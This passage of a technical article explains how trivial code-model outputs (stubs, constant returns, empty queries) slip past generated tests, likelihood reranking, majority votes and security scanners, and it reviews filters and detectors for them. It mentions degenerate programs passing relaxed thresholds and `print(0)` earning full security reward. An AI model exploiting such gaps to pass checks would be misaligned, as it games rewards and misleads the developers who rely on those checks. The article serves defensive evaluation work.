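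This happened because a language model had written the tests, and many of them were poor. Human programmers checked 300 Python samples, and 49% of the programs that had failed the generated tests passed tests written by the less experienced programmers. Agreement between the generated tests and expert tests was only 0.07 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance with the same formula as floor subtraction. A strict threshold therefore discarded many correct programs, especially for hard problems.

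Lowering the pass threshold from 100% to 70% improved the result on LBPP, a difficult benchmark, by about one point when the tests deliberately covered edge cases. With the simplest tests, it lowered the result by half a point because it let in more of what Gureja and colleagues call "incorrect or degenerate solutions". Correctness still mattered, since a model trained on solutions that passed did three points better than one trained on solutions to the same problems that failed nearly every test.

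A developer who relaxes the threshold should set it well above the floor of each task. A 60% threshold lets `return False` into the training data for any task where 60% of the tests expect False. Applying the threshold to the corrected score avoids this. For the task with nine empty lists, a corrected score of 0.70 requires a plain score of 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or about 0.84, so a program has to pass at least 17 of the 20 tests.

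## Removing trivial programs from a pool of candidates

Many systems sample dozens of programs for a task and submit one of them. Pass@k counts the task as solved if any program in the pool passes, but a user needs the system to pick a correct one, usually without access to the tests used to evaluate it. Trivial programs tend to be a small part of the pool, but some common selection methods favour them so strongly that they are often submitted.

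### Why the likeliest program is often too short

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. The simplest way to choose is to take the program with the highest total probability. This is the product of its token probabilities, usually computed as a sum of logarithms. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so every extra token lowers the sum, and an almost empty function body has hardly any tokens. The table uses made-up probabilities:

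| Function body | Tokens | Probability of each | Sum of logarithms | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pass` | 2 | 0.10 | −4.6 | −2.30 |
| A correct solution | 40 | 0.85 | −6.5 | −0.16 |
| A long run of similar print statements | 300 | 0.97 | −9.1 | −0.03 |

`pass` has the highest total log-probability because it has so few tokens, even though each one was unlikely. The usual correction is to rank by the average log-probability per token, but this favors repetitive programs. After a few similar print statements the next one is easy to predict, so the repetitive program now ranks first.

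Sampling more programs can therefore make the final choice worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a trivial program. Zhang and colleagues saw this with an OpenAI Codex model on a cleaned-up version of MBPP. Choosing by either the sum or the average became less accurate once the pool was large.

### Coder-Reviewer reranking

Their method, Coder-Reviewer reranking, seems to be the first systematic treatment of the problem. It uses the same model twice. If x is the task description and y is a program, the "Coder" score p(y|x) is the probability of the program given the description. For the "Reviewer" score p(x|y), the prompt shows the program first, and the model calculates the probability of the description. The method picks the program with the highest product:

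p(y|x) · p(x|y)

The description has a low probability after a trivial program. Suppose it has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 after the correct solution but only 0.1 after `pass`. The Reviewer scores, as natural logarithms, are then −6.9 for the correct solution and −23.0 for `pass`. Adding the Coder scores from the table gives −13.4 and −27.6, so the correct solution ranks higher.

When Zhang and colleagues planted their degenerate programs among real samples, the Reviewer score tended to favour the one with only a comment repeating the description, since copied text is easy to predict. The Coder score favoured the lone return statement, and its per-token average favoured the print statements. The product of the Coder and Reviewer scores was less prone to all three errors, because a program needs to score well on both.

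Zhang and colleagues also cleaned up the pool before ranking it:

- They dropped empty programs, and Python functions whose body held only `return` or `pass`.
- They dropped programs that the zlib compression tool could shrink to less than a quarter of their size, which catches heavy repetition.
- They deleted comments and emptied printed messages, and they gave all functions a standard name, so that a program couldn't score well by echoing the description.

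To measure the effect of these rules, they ran the ranking methods again without them:

| Way of choosing | HumanEval score with the rules | Points lost without them, HumanEval | Points lost without them, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Coder (sum) | 45.1 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Coder (average per token) | 60.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer | 61.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Coder-Reviewer | 56.7 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
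| Coder-Reviewer (averages) | 62.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Judging by the first row, the rules rejected few programs. If all of them were wrong, dropping about 2.4% of the HumanEval pool would account for the rise from 48.0 to 49.2. Yet the rules improved likelihood ranking by 7.1 points. Zhang and colleagues omitted all the rules at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the filter for `return` and `pass`.

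The rules catch only the most obvious cases. Even with them, choosing the likeliest program on HumanEval did worse than choosing at random.

When the task description includes example tests, running them works better than either score. In *DOCE*, Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) sampled 50 programs per task from CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, and compared several ways of choosing one on HumanEval+. A random choice was correct 30.2% of the time, the per-token average 38.7% and a version of Coder-Reviewer 40.5%. Choosing a program that passed the examples raised this to 59.7%. Running the examples will not remove a stub that always returns the same constant if every example expects that constant.

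### Choice by agreement

Another approach is to run all the candidates on the same inputs and pick one whose outputs match those of many others. This needs inputs but no expected outputs. AlphaCode groups programs with identical outputs and gives priority to the larger groups, while CodeT groups programs by which generated tests they pass. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) divides the candidates into two groups by behaviour and takes the most typical program from the larger one.

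*UCoder* (2025) explains that such methods rely on correct programs all giving the same outputs and wrong ones failing in different ways. Trivial programs are the exception, because two stubs that return None agree on every input.

Suppose a task asks for the average of a list and doesn't mention empty lists. A model writes ten programs, of which four are stubs and six are reasonable solutions:

| Programs | [2, 4] | [5] | [] |
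|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stubs | None | None | None |
| 3 solutions | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 3 solutions | 3.0 | 5.0 | error |

If programs must agree on every input to be grouped together, the four stubs win because they form the largest group. The six solutions agree on every ordinary list, but one edge case splits them into two groups of three.

A softer rule gives credit for partial agreement. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, score a program by counting, over all the other candidates and all inputs, how often the outputs match. They chose this rule precisely because valid programs may differ on an edge case. However, they first discard every program that crashes on any input, and this changes the result of the example:

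| Rule | Each stub | Each solution that returns 0 | Each solution that raises an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of identical group | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Matching outputs, errors count as outputs | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Matching outputs, crashing programs discarded | 9 | 6 | discarded |

A stub that returns None never crashes, so a rule that discards crashing programs can only remove other candidates. Generated inputs are often unusual or invalid, and a correct program may raise an error on them. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) tested a strict vote that discards any program that raises an error on the generated inputs. It scored between 44% and 77% on HumanEval+ with various Gemini models, whereas taking the first program with valid syntax scored at least 90.9%. Most of that loss was unrelated to stubs. Often every candidate raised an error on at least one input, so the vote had no programs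 left to choose from.

Their own method records the type of error as an output, which keeps programs that raise errors in the pool. But it still prefers groups that never raise an error, so it can choose a single stub over any number of correct programs that all raise an error on one invalid input. It then takes the shortest program from the winning group. This is harmless if the programs in that group behave the same on every input. But if none of the inputs tested is a Woodall number, `return False` falls into the same group as the correct checkers and would be selected from that group because it is the shortest.

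Varied inputs are the best protection against trivial programs. Jiang and colleagues had a model list kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then write five examples of each. With one of the Gemini models, their method scored 97.2% on these inputs, 89.4% on random ones and 86.6% on the examples from the task description. When the inputs were the same, three voting rules gave almost the same results.

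More samples don't help if stubs outnumber the correct programs. *CoSPlay* (2026) proves that, with enough random inputs and enough samples, the largest group of identical programs will be the correct one. The proof assumes that no wrong program gives any particular output with a probability above some β < 1, so the chance that it produces a particular list of R outputs is at most β^R, which shrinks towards zero as R grows. A stub gives its one output with probability 1, so the assumption fails. If 9% of a model's samples are identical stubs and 5% are correct, drawing more samples makes it more certain that the stubs will form the larger group.

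*Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (To, Nguyen and Bui, 2023) reports that on HumanEval, pairs of wrong programs that matched on more than 70% of outputs made up about 3% of all pairs. A pool with so few matching pairs can still include a large block of identical stubs, because a block that makes up 17% of the pool accounts for about 3% of its pairs (0.17² ≈ 0.03). On a hard task where 10% of the samples are correct, such a block would win the vote.

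Launer and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to agree with the majority of its own solutions. Its average score on LiveCodeBench rose from 30.8% to 36.9%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. That drop is within the margin of error, though it occurred in all four training runs. They think the model stopped improving because its attempts agreed strongly on wrong solutions, which training then rewarded. They don't report how many of those solutions were trivial.

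### Accidental passes when the tests are uncertain

A system can also have a model write complete tests, with expected values, and choose the program that passes the most. Then both the programs and the tests may be wrong. Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, treat each test result as uncertain evidence. Their system keeps a probability that each program is correct and a probability that each test is valid, and updates both as it runs the programs. It needs to know how often a pass is misleading, and uses three rates:

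| Kind of pass | Name in BACE | Rate for generated tests | Rate for the task's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, wrong test | false pass (α) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Wrong program, valid test | accidental pass (β) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong program, wrong test | coincidental pass (γ) | 0.25 | 0 |

Every program starts with a 20% probability of being correct, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). The examples in the task description are certainly valid, so a correct program always passes them, and a single failure reduces the probability to zero. A wrong program passes each one with probability 0.2, so each pass multiplies the odds by 1/0.2 = 5. After three passes the odds are 0.25 × 125 = 31.25, or a probability of 97%.

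A generated test counts for much less. If b is the probability that the test is valid, a pass multiplies the program's odds by

(b + α(1 − b)) / (βb + γ(1 − b))

With b at its starting value of 0.2, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 0.28/0.24, or about 1.17. If b later rises to 0.9, a pass multiplies them by 4.4. This example ignores the damping that BACE can apply to each update. A test gains credibility when plausible programs pass it. With these rates, a pass by a program with less than about a 5% chance of being correct lowers the test's credibility. This is sensible for a test that stubs pass, provided that the stubs have already failed an example.

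BACE's main weakness is that it fixes β, the probability that a wrong program passes a test. Suppose a yes/no task has three examples that all expect False. `return False` passes them all, and BACE gives it a 97% probability of being correct. If wrong programs for this kind of task pass such an example 90% of the time, each pass should multiply the odds by only 1/0.9, and the probability after three passes would be 26%. The calculation also treats the three passes as independent evidence, but a program that always returns False and passes the first example is certain to pass the other two. BACE could estimate β for each task by running a few stubs on the examples.

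Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems. With the open model GPT-OSS-120b, BACE solved 72.5%, compared with 67.5% for the best rival system. AgentCoder, which treats all its generated tests as correct, solved 52.1%, less than the 57.5% the model achieved by writing one program without any tests. On the 37 hardest problems, evolving the tests along with the programs raised the score from 44.1% to 49.6%, but scores varied by 6 to 8 points between runs, so this result is weak evidence.

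### Detecting trivial programs directly

It is simpler to find the trivial programs and deal with them before any ranking or voting. One way is to examine the syntax tree, the structure that Python builds when it reads a program. The function below checks whether a candidate ever mentions its own parameters (it assumes that the source begins with the function definition):

```python
import ast

def ignores_arguments(source):
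    function = ast.parse(source).body[0]
    parameters = {a.arg for a in function.args.args}
    names = {n.id for n in ast.walk(function)
             if isinstance(n, ast.Name)}
    return not (parameters & names)
```

This is safer than rejecting every function whose body is only a return statement, which would remove `return n % 2 == 0`, a correct test for even numbers. It also catches stubs that take two lines to return an empty list.

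The other way is to run the candidate and see whether its output ever changes:

```python
def output_is_constant(function, inputs):
    return len({repr(function(x)) for x in inputs}) == 1
```

Each check makes its own mistakes. The first four programs in the table are trivial and the last three are correct:

| Program | Syntax check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| `return []` | flags | flags |
| `return items[:0]`, which is always empty | misses | flags |
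| `return items` | misses | misses |
| `return [0] * len(items)` | misses | misses |
| A Woodall checker, run on 254, 200 and 100 | accepts | wrongly flags |
| `items.sort()`, for a task that asks to sort the list in place | accepts | wrongly flags |
| `return False`, for a setting that is always off | wrongly flags | wrongly flags |

A check that compares each output with its input, as in CodeT's definition of a trivial program, would catch `return items`. Neither check will catch the fourth program, which returns a list of zeros whose length varies. If the output check flags every candidate in the pool, the problem is probably the inputs, and the system should look for better inputs before discarding any candidates.

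The main objection to filtering is that a constant is sometimes the right answer, as the last row shows. A system choosing among candidates has no reference solution to check this against, but it may have examples. If two examples expect different outputs, no constant program can be correct, so the system can discard constants without losing a correct program. If all the examples expect the same output, or there are none, it is better to rank the flagged programs last and submit one only if every other candidate fails to run or fails an example.

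### Queries that return no rows

The same choice arises in text-to-SQL when a candidate query returns an empty result. Alpha-SQL generates many queries and takes a majority vote, in which its evaluation script discards empty results and picks the most frequent of the rest. *Memo-SQL* reports discovering this rule while trying to reproduce Alpha-SQL's published scores, which could be matched only by applying it.

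Besides objecting that a correct query can return nothing, the paper reports that neither BIRD's official code nor several other well-known systems filter out empty results. Its own rule discards only queries that fail to run. Alpha-SQL is not the only system that removes empty results, however. *LEAF-SQL* (2026) drops them, along with failed queries, before its vote.

Suppose six of nine queries return nothing and three return the same two customers. A plain vote picks the empty result, while a vote after filtering out empty results picks the two customers. The filter removes only wrong queries when the right answer has rows, but it removes every correct query when the right answer is empty. A benchmark where the right answer is rarely empty will therefore overstate the filter's value for users who often ask about things that turn out not to exist.

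*Memo-SQL* presents a competing system, so its comparison is not independent. Under its own rule, with the same Qwen model, Alpha-SQL scored 68.2% on BIRD's original development set and Memo-SQL scored 67.6%. On a corrected version of the set, Alpha-SQL scored 67.2% and Memo-SQL scored 68.5%. The objection to the filter is sound regardless of which system is better.

Giving default answers less weight is a reasonable compromise. *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (2022) describes a system that checks statements against tables by generating programs that return 1 for a supported statement and 0 for a refuted one. A program with a small mistake tends to return 0, so the system gives each 1 four votes and each 0 one vote. The default answer can still win, but only if more than 80% of the programs return 0. A text-to-SQL system could also give empty results less weight, using questions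 with known answers to choose the weight.

### Empty code in security scans

Some systems also rank programs by how few security warnings they trigger. A scanner looks for risky patterns in the code, and an empty function has none, so it triggers no warnings. For the same reason, `print(0)` received full marks for security in the staged reward described earlier.

Counting missing code as secure can also distort comparisons between models. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) asked seven models for code that is easy to write insecurely and scanned the results with Bandit and Semgrep. Five models answered every prompt, and the scanners flagged between 11.6% and 16.1% of their programs. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was only 1.8%, but it produced code for just 43% of the prompts. *SecDrift* excluded GPT-OSS 120B, which returned nothing and would otherwise have appeared to be the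 safest of the seven.

They measured completeness and function separately from security:

1. They counted how many responses contained any code.
2. They checked that the code parsed and defined at least one function that wasn't a stub. About 98% of programs met this standard overall, but only 78% of DeepSeek R1's did.
3. They ran the programs for seven of the nine basic tasks in a sandbox against a test for each task, and 95.7% passed.

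Stubs don't explain DeepSeek R1's low rate of flagged programs. The scanners flagged 6 of its 327 programs, and even if all six were among the 78% that were well formed, excluding the rest would raise the rate only to about 2.4%. The prompts DeepSeek R1 left unanswered may matter more. One task, loading stored objects from a file, produced 410 of the 515 flagged programs in the whole study, so a model that often skipped it would look safe however it wrote the rest.

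The scanners also missed real faults. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs from six categories that had no warnings and judged 24 of them vulnerable. A lack of warnings is therefore only weak evidence that a complete program is secure, and no evidence that an empty program is secure. A system that chooses among candidates should compare warnings only between programs that pass its functional tests.
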